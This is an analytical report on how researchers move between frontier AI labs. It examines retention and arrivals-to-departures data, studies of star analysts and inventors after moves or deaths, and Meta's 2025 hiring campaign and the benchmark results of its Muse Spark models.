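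The 2026 report did not update the retention rates, but it put annual attrition at large technology companies at about 9 per cent for engineers and about 13 per cent for sales and design staff. Anthropic's turnover is close to the rate for engineers, and OpenAI's is about twice that rate. The comparison is loose because the 9 per cent includes engineers who have been in their jobs for many years.

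### Arrivals and departures

Zeki's data more closely match the people the talent argument is about. Nolan reports that in August 2026 Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. The count included research scientists, research engineers and "members of technical staff", but not managers, executives, interns or non-technical employees. Some of the most important research leads have management titles, so they would be missing. Zeki also relies on public information, so it may undercount the rest. In a press release, Zeki Data (2025) called its dataset the most accurate of its kind ever created, but outsiders can't easily check that claim because the dataset is proprietary.

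Zeki's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people a company hires for each one who leaves in the same period. In 2025 the ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, which was not yet over when Zeki compiled the data.

Fast growth inflates these ratios, so they don't reliably measure loyalty. Suppose two labs each start the year with 1,000 researchers and each lose 100. If one hires 1,600 people and the other hires 300, their ratios are 16 and 3, even though their researchers are equally likely to leave.

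A little algebra removes the effect of growth. Let D be the number of departures in a year, N the staff at the start, g the growth rate and r the arrivals-to-departures ratio. Arrivals are r × D, and arrivals minus departures must equal g × N. Therefore:

D / N = g / (r − 1)

According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 per cent a year and OpenAI's by 97 per cent. Dividing 1.52 by 21 gives yearly departures of about 7 per cent of starting staff for Anthropic, and dividing 0.97 by 4.7 gives about 21 per cent for OpenAI. After the correction, Anthropic's advantage is still about threefold, down from nearly fourfold.

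These percentages are rough because the inputs cover different periods. The growth rates are averages over several years, apparently since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025 alone. If OpenAI's research staff grew by only 50 per cent in 2025, it lost about 11 per cent of its starting staff, not 21. If Anthropic's grew by 200 per cent, it lost almost 10 per cent. Starting staff is also a small base, because some of the leavers joined during the year. Using average staff over the year would lower the original estimates to about 4 per cent for Anthropic and 14 per cent for OpenAI.

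The fall in DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures is even harder to interpret. If DeepMind lost a steady 10 per cent of its researchers every year, a ratio of 12 would mean that it was growing by 110 per cent a year, and a ratio of 2 would mean growth of 10 per cent. A hiring slowdown could therefore explain the whole fall, even if researchers were no more likely to leave. But if DeepMind had grown throughout at 27 per cent a year, its average in Zeki's data, departures would have risen from about 2.5 per cent of staff a year to 27 per cent. The early ratio may also be too high, because Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind in April 2023 and Zeki may have counted Brain's researchers as new arrivals.

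Zeki also reports that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in language models and multimodal systems (models that handle images or sound as well as text). Over 12 months, 19.2 per cent of the people who left specialised in those areas, compared with 15.6 per cent of those who joined. But at two arrivals per departure, DeepMind would gain about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. Their number would fall only if it hired fewer than about 1.2 people for each one who left. DeepMind could still be worse off if the leavers were more experienced, which a headcount doesn't measure.

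Average tenure, another popular measure, has the same problem. According to Yu's *Careers at OpenAI*, the workforce data company Live Data Technologies followed 1,300 LinkedIn profiles connected with OpenAI from January 2023 to March 2026. The average tenure of American employees was around 16 months, which the recruitment site TalentProfile took as a sign of a transient workforce. OpenAI's headcount had roughly quadrupled in that time. A company that quadruples steadily over three years would have an average tenure of about 26 months even if nobody left, and less if most of the hiring came late.

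### Who hires from whom

Anthropic is the leading destination for researchers who leave DeepMind. Nolan reports that in the 12 months before August 2026, 25 per cent of them joined Anthropic, 21 per cent joined Meta and 14 per cent joined OpenAI.

DeepMind has also lost its dominance in recruitment near its London base. Its share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26, the sharpest drop Zeki recorded for any major lab in any region. Anthropic and Mistral AI, a French lab, gained most. Part of the drop is due to other companies hiring more. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring across the sector had grown by 23 per cent a year since 2022. If hiring in this region grew at that rate for three years and DeepMind's stayed level, its share would have fallen to only about 26 per cent.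 DeepMind therefore probably did hire fewer people in the region, though its hiring would have fallen much less than its share.

The most quoted figures on moves between labs come from SignalFire, which reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire did not say whether it had adjusted these ratios for company size. If it hadn't, they exaggerate how much engineers prefer Anthropic.

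Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI has 2,000 engineers and Anthropic has 500. In one year 40 people move from OpenAI to Anthropic and five move the other way, a ratio of 8 to 1. That is 2 per cent of OpenAI's engineers and 1 per cent of Anthropic's, so an OpenAI engineer is only twice as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic engineer is to move to OpenAI. If Anthropic also had twice as many vacancies as OpenAI that year, that difference could arise even if engineers had no preference for Anthropic. SignalFire conceded that some of the moves from DeepMind to Anthropic were to be expected, because DeepMind had a larger team of long-serving staff and Anthropic was the fashionable new company.

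Many people who leave a frontier lab don't join a direct competitor. Those who left OpenAI in the Live Data sample went to more than 150 organisations, many of them small start-ups, investment firms and universities. According to TalentProfile, only Anthropic, Meta, Google and Thinking Machines hired more than 15 each. This spread limits how much of OpenAI's research capacity any one rival gained by hiring, but it does less to protect OpenAI's secrets.

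### What larger studies add

Academic researchers have used much bigger samples, though most of their data end before the current contest between the labs. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to map how AI workers moved between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They found that hiring had become more concentrated, with the top tenth of companies receiving 73 per cent of the AI workers who moved in 2022, up from 56 per cent in 2010.

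The companies at the centre of AI hiring kept changing, however. Li and colleagues ranked companies by PageRank, which gives a high score to companies that attract people from other high-scoring companies. Of the American companies in the top tenth, 72.6 per cent were still there a year later, compared with 90.5 per cent in the ranking for other workers. Some of that difference may be chance, because far fewer AI workers than other workers change jobs and a few extra hires can move a company up or down, but a central position in AI hiring still does not look very secure.

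Part of the case for talent as a durable advantage is that strong researchers attract others. In the same study, Li and colleagues tested whether AI hiring builds on itself in this way. They modelled a company's new AI hires as proportional to its past AI hires raised to a power. If the power is above 1, companies that have already hired many people gain more than their proportional share of new hires. The estimate for the United States was 1.046 for AI workers and 0.965 for other workers. At those values, a company with ten times another's past hires would attract about 11 times as many new AI workers, but only about nine times as many new workers of other kinds. The advantage is therefore small, and the researchers note that it may just reflect lasting differences in how attractive companies are or how many people they can afford to hire.

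These findings cover a much broader group than the people who train frontier models. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central American companies in 2022. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) also identified AI workers from keywords in their job titles and descriptions. It counted about 1.2 million in American data for 2010 to 2023, nearly 60 times as many people as Zeki tracks.

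Two studies cover published researchers, who more closely resemble the labs' own recruits, but both deal mainly with moves from universities to companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. The share of academics who left for industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent over the 2010s and early 2020s. About 70 per cent of those who left were still in industry five years later.

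After 2017, young researchers became more likely to move to incumbents, which Akcigit and colleagues define as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate of these moves rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent, while moves to other firms stayed flat. Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of the increase may reflect its reclassification as an incumbent. The data end in 2021, before the rush to OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which would count as young firms.

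Employers find many of these people through their papers. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the probability of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. An employer that spotted a researcher early may therefore have to pay her more or lose her once she publishes.

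### The routes between companies

AI researchers sometimes return to companies they have left. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, left Google to found the start-up Character.AI, returned in a deal worth more than $2 billion, and then left for OpenAI.

Some AI employees leave established companies for start-ups. In the months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, OpenAI quietly hired at least five Google AI employees who were instrumental in getting it ready, according to Victor's *OpenAI's Hidden Weapon*. Google has remained OpenAI's largest source of recruits. It supplied roughly a quarter of OpenAI's hires over about three years, and Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft together supplied nearly half, according to a workforce analysis summarised in Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*.

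OpenAI then became a place that people left to start companies. *Pathways to AGI* calculates that the founders of Thinking Machines had each spent about three to four years at OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders two to four years. It concludes that the most technically significant people don't stay anywhere for long. But founders are a biased sample, since they all left. To know how long such people usually stay, we would also have to count the equally important researchers who didn't leave.

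Start-ups lose people to bigger companies too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that by the summer of 2026, Thinking Machines had lost four of its co-founders within a year. The latest, Lilian Weng, was reportedly rejoining OpenAI. Fortune (2026) suggests this is partly because new labs can't afford to pay many employees the high six-figure or seven-figure cash packages offered by Google, Meta or OpenAI, even though they can give their founding teams shares that might one day be worth billions. Employees may also see the new labs' stock options as riskier.

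Researchers often return to a former employer. One in five of the AI software engineers Google hired in 2025 had worked there before, according to TechRadar's *Quite a few of the AI software engineers hired by Google*, which cites CNBC. An early example was Jacob Devlin, who left Google for OpenAI in January 2023 after complaining internally about how Google trained its Bard chatbot. *AI Boomerang*, by Victor and Efrati, reported later that year that he was back in his old job.

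Returning to a former employer makes economic sense if much of a researcher's skill is specific to that company, because she can use it again if she comes back before the software and teams have changed. She may also have learned how a competitor works. A retention rate doesn't capture these benefits, because it counts her departure as a loss even if she returns six months later.

### Why researchers say they move

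Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people left because of large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, falling morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Some also disliked DeepMind's shift towards Google's products. A former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab." Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that DeepMind's ratio declined as limits on publishing research tightened, though the timing is also consistent with the other explanations.

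A former OpenAI employee had made a similar complaint earlier, quoted in OODA Loop's *The OpenAI Talent Exodus Gives Rivals an Opening* as saying that people who liked research "are being forced to do product." General research roles fell from 23 per cent of OpenAI's job postings in 2021 to 4.4 per cent in 2024. That is consistent with the employee's account, although a growing company can reduce research's share of its postings without cutting the number of research jobs. Radical Ventures, an investment firm, thinks commercial pressure at the larger labs is why researchers now join "neolabs", well-funded research start-ups such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence that offer the freedom larger labs used to. It expects neolabs that succeed to come under the same pressure, and the cycle to repeat.

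People disagree about how much money matters. Radical Ventures, which invests in start-ups, believes that pay is no longer the main consideration, and that once researchers are financially secure they care more about autonomy, access to compute, the company's mission and the quality of their colleagues. The firm has an interest in saying so, since start-ups can rarely outbid Google. Researchers may also prefer to tell reporters that they moved for the mission. But a source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was worried about people joining his company for the money.

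The best data on pay concern moves out of universities. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers who went into industry earned 63 per cent more afterwards than comparable researchers who moved between universities. Among scientists in general the premium was 23 per cent. These figures don't show how many would have moved for less, and the difference in pay between two frontier labs is much smaller.

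How long a company can keep its researchers depends partly on what motivates them. Any rival with enough money can match a cash offer. Anthropic and OpenAI can offer shares in a company that hasn't yet gone public, which Google and Meta can't, but they will lose that advantage if they list. Mission and research freedom are harder for a rival to copy, although a company can destroy its own, as some DeepMind staff believe their company did.

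Some researchers also have a reason to move soon. Axios reports that they fear losing bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of building models. If that fear is widespread, people are now taking offers they might have put off for a few years, and today's turnover is higher than it would otherwise be.

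## Do star researchers perform as well after they move?

When a star researcher joins a rival, her old lab loses all her future work, but the rival may not gain as much, because her productivity depends on colleagues she works well with and her employer's tools, data and money as well as her own ability. Economists and management scholars have tried to separate these factors in other professions, mostly with data from before 2013.

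### Star analysts on Wall Street

The best-known evidence concerns stock analysts, who research companies for an investment bank's clients. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American banks from 1988 to 1996. They called an analyst a star if the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked her among the best in her industry in any of those years. Money managers voted to decide the ranking, and fewer than 5 per cent of analysts made the list in 1996.

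When star Wall Street analysts changed banks, 46 per cent did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20 per cent on average and had still not returned to its old level five years later. Their skill had seemed likely to transfer, because those who moved usually stayed in New York, covered the same industry and served the same clients. Eighty-five per cent of the people the researchers interviewed on Wall Street believed that an analyst's performance didn't depend on the bank.

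People at the top of a ranking tend to slip later even if they stay where they are, so comparing stars who move with their own best years can make moving look more harmful than it is. Comparing them with stars who stayed is more informative, as is separating the moves by destination. The researchers treated the six biggest banks as stronger than the other 72 because those six gave their staff far more resources.

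| Destination | Share of moves | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar bank | 57% | Lower for two years, then level with stars who had stayed |
| Weaker bank | About 25% | The largest fall |
| Stronger bank | 18% | No significant fall, but no improvement either |

*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008), the academic version of the research, added a comparison between people who moved alone and people who brought colleagues. People who moved alone had one of the steepest declines in performance, while those who brought teammates had no significant decline, even in the long term.

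Stars who moved between similar banks recovered after two years, and stars who moved to stronger banks never dipped, so the lasting part of the average fall must come mostly from the quarter who moved to weaker banks. The two-year dip seems to come from having to learn a new employer's systems, and the lasting fall from having worse resources. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that his old assistant could have found in under an hour.

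But the stars did not move at random. Strong banks presumably hired analysts they expected to do well, and an analyst who can persuade a whole team to follow her may be unusually good. The votes may also partly reflect the bank as well as the analyst. At Sanford C. Bernstein, a strong sales team passed the analysts' recommendations on to clients, and an analyst who lost that kind of support could drop in the ranking without doing worse research.

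Groysberg and colleagues concluded that companies cannot gain an advantage by hiring stars from outside. When a bank announced such a hire, its share price fell by 0.74 per cent on average, a loss of about $24 million in market value. About 36 per cent of the hired stars left within three years, and another 29 per cent left in the two years after that. Research summarised by IESE, a Spanish business school, found that hiring a star analyst also made the firm's existing analysts perform worse, because the newcomer took more resources from them than she gave back in know-how.

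If stars perform worse after they move, the bank that hires them loses out, but the bank that already employs them could benefit. *Hiring away star performers from competitors?* (2008), a digest of the research, calls stars "imperfectly mobile resources" and therefore a possible source of lasting advantage. This is the imperfect mobility that Peteraf required.

A 20 per cent fall in output after a move gives a star's current lab little protection against rival bids. Suppose a researcher is worth $10 million a year to her lab, and that after moving to an equally strong rival she would produce 20 per cent less for two years and then recover. Over four years she would be worth $40 million to her lab and $36 million to the rival. If the rival bids the full $36 million, her lab has to match it to keep her, which leaves the lab $4 million, or 10 per cent of her value. If she could avoid the fall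 by bringing her team, the rival could bid the full $40 million and her lab would be left with nothing.

### What collaborators lose

Analysts choose when to move, so it is hard to tell whether a move caused a change in their performance. Studies of sudden deaths avoid this problem, and they also show how much a researcher's colleagues depended on her.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active, and 5,267 of their coauthors at American medical schools. It compared these coauthors with similar scientists whose star collaborators had not died. After a star's death, the coauthors' output of papers, weighted by how often the journals are cited, fell by about 8 per cent. Their output of papers written without the star fell by about 5 per cent. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and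 their output never recovered.

When a star scientist died, her coauthors seem to have suffered more from losing her ideas than from losing her connections. Their output tended to fall more if the star was heavily cited, but not if she was especially well funded. It fell most among those who worked on topics closest to hers, but no more at her own institution than elsewhere. Only about 12 per cent of coauthors worked at the star's institution when she died, so other employers bore most of the loss. An AI lab that keeps its work secret would bear more of the loss itself, because more of a researcher's collaborators would be on its own staff. Azoulay and colleagues warned that collaboration may work differently in fields that depend more on capital equipment, as frontier AI does.

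Ordinary inventors depend on each other too. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American patent and tax records from 1996 to 2012 to identify 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They compared 14,150 co-inventors of these people with 13,350 co-inventors of matched inventors who had not died. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors of those who died earned about 4 per cent less, or $7,000 a year, than they otherwise would have. Their patent output, weighted by citations, was 15 per cent lower.

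After an inventor died, their co-inventors' patenting fell by about 9 per cent, averaged over the following years. Most of the loss was work the pair would have done together, since the fall is only about 3 per cent if patents shared with the dead inventor are left out. Other inventors at the same company who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor patented slightly more, perhaps because the death freed up resources or a promotion.

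Jaravel and colleagues attribute the loss to team-specific capital, the skills and knowledge that are useful only within a particular collaboration. This capital grows as people work together, so a company can't replace it just by hiring someone equally able. The partnership's value didn't come from sharing an employer, since the loss was about as large when one of the two inventors worked at a university and the other at a private firm.

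When a scientist resigns, her former colleagues lose a collaborator much as they would if she had died, but a competitor also gains her skills.

A star's absence can also help people with other ideas. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after an eminent life scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field but outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. A lab whose research chief leaves might similarly start trying approaches the chief had dismissed. But the outsiders in the study only had to enter a field, while a lab would need to already have or hire people with other ideas.

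### Person, team or employer?

Estimates of how much performance depends on the individual rather than the firm vary widely. Groysberg and colleagues cite a study of 2,086 mutual fund managers that attributed 30 per cent of a fund's performance to the manager and 70 per cent to the institution. *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Cabral, Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues, 2020) used patent data and estimated that inventors' own skills were 5 to 10 times as important as their firms' capabilities in explaining why some inventors produce more than others. The data covered more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed American companies over 37 years, according to NYU Stern, where two of the researchers work.

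The inventor study explains differences in output between people, but not how much each person could do at another employer. That limits what it can show about AI researchers who move, even though it looks like the better guide to AI research because it covers people who invent things. If every lab gave each researcher the same number of chips, all the differences in output would come from the researchers, and the employer's measured share would be zero. But a researcher who moved to a company without chips could still achieve almost nothing.

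Cabral and colleagues also found that highly talented inventors are attracted to firms that employ other talented inventors, which supports one premise of the case for talent as a durable advantage. But the same inventors are also drawn to firms whose own capabilities for invention are weak, and such firms have little to keep them if their colleagues leave.

The strongest evidence that individual researchers matter comes from the early biotechnology industry. Zucker, Darby and Brewer's *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* examines when and where American biotech companies started between 1976 and 1989. The main factor was the number of highly productive "star" scientists working nearby, and their effect was separate from that of a great university. Once the researchers accounted for the scientists, areas with more venture capital firms had fewer new companies,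 so money did not explain the pattern.

Zucker and colleagues explain this by "natural excludability". If very few people know how to use a discovery, others can't exploit it even without a patent, and the scientists who can use it earn unusually high returns. This matches Coff's argument about who keeps the gain. The effect may not last, since they describe stars as the scarce input "at least early in the process". In *Commercializing Knowledge*, Zucker, Darby and Armstrong similarly say that star scientists define a firm's technology, at least after a breakthrough.

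The biotech study offers little evidence about how stars perform after a move, because it describes its stars as "immobile" and companies sprang up around them. It also counts the companies founded, many of which may have failed. The study shows that knowledge held by a few people can decide where an industry begins, but not how well an established lab's researchers would do at a competitor.

### Why a group departure is more dangerous

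When one researcher leaves, a lab can lose more than that person's work. Suppose a team has five equally productive researchers, and the 15 per cent loss that Jaravel and colleagues found among co-inventors applies to those who stay. If one person leaves, the lab loses her fifth of the team's output plus 15 per cent of what the other four produce, or 32 per cent in total. If all five leave together, the lab loses all of the team's output, but no teammates remain to become less productive.

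Scattered departures could therefore reduce the old employer's output more per leaver than a group departure does, by 32 per cent of a team's work compared with 20 per cent. Group departures are more dangerous for other reasons. When a whole team leaves, no teammates remain to train replacements and pass on their tacit knowledge, so the lab may no longer be able to do that kind of work. The competitor also gets people who already know how to work together. And ties to colleagues no longer discourage people from leaving, because their colleagues are going with them.

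Inventor teams often stay together across employers. Jaravel and colleagues looked at teams that applied for a patent in 2002 and at the other patents their members applied for between 1997 and 2007. About 30 per cent of these other patents included at least one other member of the team, as did about 22 per cent of those that belonged to a different organisation.

Bankruptcies are another test, because they push out people who might not have chosen to leave. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, found that inventors who depended on teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. But people who had worked together were likely to move to a new firm together, and those who did became more productive. Groysberg and Abrahams studied more than 40 prominent team moves, or "lift outs", and also found that intact teams can have an impact very quickly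 because their members already trust each other. Anthropic's founding was a move of this kind.

Other group moves have gone badly. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 professionals to County NatWest Securities, the American securities arm of a British bank. Most of the stars left within two years because they could not rebuild their businesses there. Barclays' investment bank also hired 40 analysts and salespeople from Drexel in 1990, and within a year it had pushed out the head of its equities division over losses.

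Both buyers were trying to enter a market where they were weak. Their experience fits the finding that analysts do worst when they move to a firm with fewer resources, and it suggests that bringing colleagues doesn't fully make up for that. A team that moves together can keep its trust and habits but loses the old employer's reputation and systems. A company that acquires a start-up for its staff also risks the team later leaving together.

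### Do the findings apply to AI researchers?

There is little direct evidence on how well AI researchers perform after changing companies. The closest study, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), covered 60,701 AI researchers, about 8 per cent of whom had moved from universities to industry. The movers had the highest publication totals and average citations of any group. Companies may have hired the best academics, so this does not show that moving made them more productive. A proper test would compare the same people before and after they moved, as the Wall Street research did.

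Papers are also a poor measure of what someone does at a company. In the same data, researchers who had spent their whole careers in industry published the fewest papers a year, but their papers received about twice as many citations on average as academics' papers. *Voices of Her* (2023), a study of gender differences in AI publishing, found that researchers who stopped publishing were more likely than others to work only in industry. A researcher who stops publishing after joining a frontier lab may be more productive than ever, on work her employer keeps secret. Moves between two such labs are even harder to study because both keep work secret.

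Until someone measures how well AI researchers perform after they move, the best guide is how closely their work resembles the jobs in the other studies. Several similarities between labs should make AI skill portable. The leading language models all build on the Transformer, many researchers use the same open-source programming tools, and many labs train on Nvidia's chips. Someone who has learned to spot a flawed experiment at one lab should also be able to spot one at another.

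But researchers who move leave behind their lab's private code, datasets and records of failed experiments, and their new employer may use different software or, like Google, its own chips. Research on American football players suggests that how well performance carries over depends on the job, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?*. At an AI lab, a research lead's judgement about which ideas to try probably transfers more easily than an infrastructure engineer's knowledge of one cluster.

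Groysberg told American Banker, in *How Women Succeed on Wall Street*, that women analysts moved between banks more successfully than men because they relied more on themselves and on contacts outside the firm. An AI researcher who works mainly with people at universities or on open-source projects can keep those collaborators when she moves, while one who works only on secret projects will leave most of hers behind unless they move too.

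Access to compute is probably the most important difference between employers for AI researchers. Joining a lab with far fewer chips is like moving from Merrill Lynch to a small bank, except that the shortage may make some experiments impossible rather than just slow. The lab with the most compute per researcher should therefore have some protection against smaller rivals. It has much less protection against labs with similar clusters, and many of the people who leave Google DeepMind join such labs.

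If those moves went like moves between similar banks, a researcher would need about two years to regain her old performance, which is a long time in an industry where a company can lose its lead in months. But AI researchers may adjust faster than analysts did, because methods and tools change so often that even people who stay have to keep learning new ones.

A researcher who starts slowly at a new lab can still reveal the old lab's secrets. She can spend months struggling with unfamiliar software and still tell her new colleagues in her first week which approach worked at her last job and which ones wasted a year.

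## Can a company buy a leading research team?

A rich company can recruit researchers one at a time or pay a start-up for a group that already works together. Meta spent heavily on recruiting individuals in 2025, while Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have made some of the biggest deals for groups. Both methods bring in people who have just shown that they are willing to change employers.

### Meta's campaign in 2025

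In April 2025 Meta released two models in its Llama 4 family and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which it still hadn't released two months later. According to Fortune (2026), critics accused the company of training the models on public test questions to raise their scores, and a Meta executive denied this. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, decided to rebuild the company's AI research around new people.

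Meta began its attempt to buy a leading team on 12 June 2025, when it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, as O'Brien (2025) reports in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*. Scale supplies AI developers with human-labelled training data. Its co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead a new "superintelligence" team. Wang had made his name in business rather than research, so Meta was mainly buying an organiser. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), the shares carried no votes, and only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to follow him.

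Meta's $14.3 billion also bought nearly half of a working company, so the cost of hiring Wang and his colleagues was only what Meta paid above the value of the shares. That was nothing if the shares were worth the full $14.3 billion, and about $7 billion if they were worth half as much.

The deal itself made a loss more likely because Scale's customers would now be sharing data with a company half owned by a competitor. Scale said those customers included every leading developer of language models. Particle.news' *Meta Finalizes $14.8 Billion Scale AI Investment* reported that Google and Microsoft were among the clients moving away.

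Zuckerberg then went after researchers at other labs. The three founders of OpenAI's Zurich office, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, announced in late June that they were joining Meta. Days later Fortune (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that Meta had recruited four more people from OpenAI. Meta also hired Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, and Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub. In July Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo that named 11 key recruits, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026).

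When Mira Murati, the head of Thinking Machines, turned Zuckerberg down, he approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees. None of them left at the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes.

### How much did Meta offer?

The most famous figure came from Sam Altman, chief executive of Meta's competitor OpenAI, who said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in pay each year. Entrepreneur's *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'* reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees Altman was "just being dishonest" in suggesting that everyone got such offers. In a fuller version of his remarks, quoted by Siegler, Bosworth said that a small number of leadership roles commanded a premium, and that the $100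 million was not a sign-on bonus but "all these different things".

Lucas Beyer, a former OpenAI researcher, called the idea that he was getting $100 million "fake news" (Fortune, *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water*, 2025). Two months later, Fortune (2025) wrote that multiple sources had confirmed signing bonuses of that size. Both accounts could be accurate if only a few people received such bonuses.

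Newspapers reported larger packages for particular people:

- Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, reportedly turned down a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. That total assumed top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price, and Meta disputed it.
- Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down $125 million and then accepted about $250 million over four years, according to a New York Times report summarised by Asianet Newsable.
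- Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's work on large models, accepted $200 million over several years, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. A Meta spokesman said that the press had misrepresented the company's pay packages.

If the report about Deitke is right, his package averaged $62.5 million a year. Median pay for a research scientist at Meta was around $400,000, and Fortune (2025) notes that shares and bonuses can double or triple a salary there. Even a research scientist paid three times the median would have earned about a fiftieth as much as Deitke.

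Meta's accounts show that the hiring was expensive overall, but not what Meta paid each person. In its 2025 results, Meta told investors that employee pay would be the second-largest cause of growth in its expenses in 2026. It attributed this to technical staff, including new AI hires and a full year's pay for people it recruited in 2025.

### Who left

Some of Meta's recruits left within months. Wired reported in August 2025 that two researchers, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. Pang left for OpenAI early in 2026, after about seven months. Radical Ventures says, without giving numbers, that many of the researchers Meta poached from OpenAI and DeepMind went back to their old employers as Meta's priorities shifted and they came to doubt its mission.

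Others stayed long enough to finish a project. Jiahui Yu, one of the 11 people named in Zuckerberg's memo, left in August 2026 to start a company. In his 14 months at Meta, he helped set up its central research group, TBD Lab, and his team released a language model, an image generator and a video generator.

Tulloch's case shows that a researcher's decision to refuse or accept an offer may not last. He worked at Meta for 11 years before leaving for OpenAI in 2023, according to Yang (杨, 2026) on the Chinese site DoNews. He refused the billion-dollar package but rejoined Meta a few months later, in October 2025, for undisclosed pay, and left again after 11 months. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that he delayed leaving until the company had launched its new AI assistant.

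These departures affected Meta differently. Someone who leaves within a month has contributed almost nothing, while Yu and Tulloch left behind finished models and colleagues who had worked on them. Meta also kept hiring. In August 2026 it recruited Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, who had rejoined OpenAI earlier that year (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Meta has not published a retention rate for the 2025 recruits, so outsiders know the names of some who left but not what share of the group has left.

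### How good were the new models?

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about ten months after the Scale deal. Kahn's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026) described it as competitive with the leading models on tests that Meta itself had published. Artificial Analysis, an outside testing company, also found it competitive. Its *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked the model behind only three others, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests in one score.

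Four more releases had followed by October. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* and *Muse Spark 1.2*, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index*, and Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (all 2026).

| Model | Released | Score at release | Position at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 18 | Well behind the leaders |
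| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 52 | Fourth |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 51 | Nine points behind the leader |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 54 | Seven points behind the leader |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | September 2026 | 62 | Third |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | 56 | Joint second |

The rankings are more informative than the scores, because Artificial Analysis has changed the index several times. By July it had rescored the original Muse Spark at 43 instead of 52. On that scale Meta gained 11 points between April and August. In September the top three models all scored at least 62, but in October the best model scored 58, so the scale must have become harder again. Raschka (2026) keeps a public record of the scores and lists those from different versions separately.

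The jump from 18 to 52 also exaggerates what the new researchers achieved. Unlike the leading models, Llama 4 Maverick did not work through a problem at length before answering, so some of the improvement came from adopting a method that competitors already used. A single test can also affect the overall score a lot. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the biggest contributor to Muse Spark 1.3's gain over its predecessor was a test of customer-service tasks at a bank, on which the score rose from 35 to 52 per cent.

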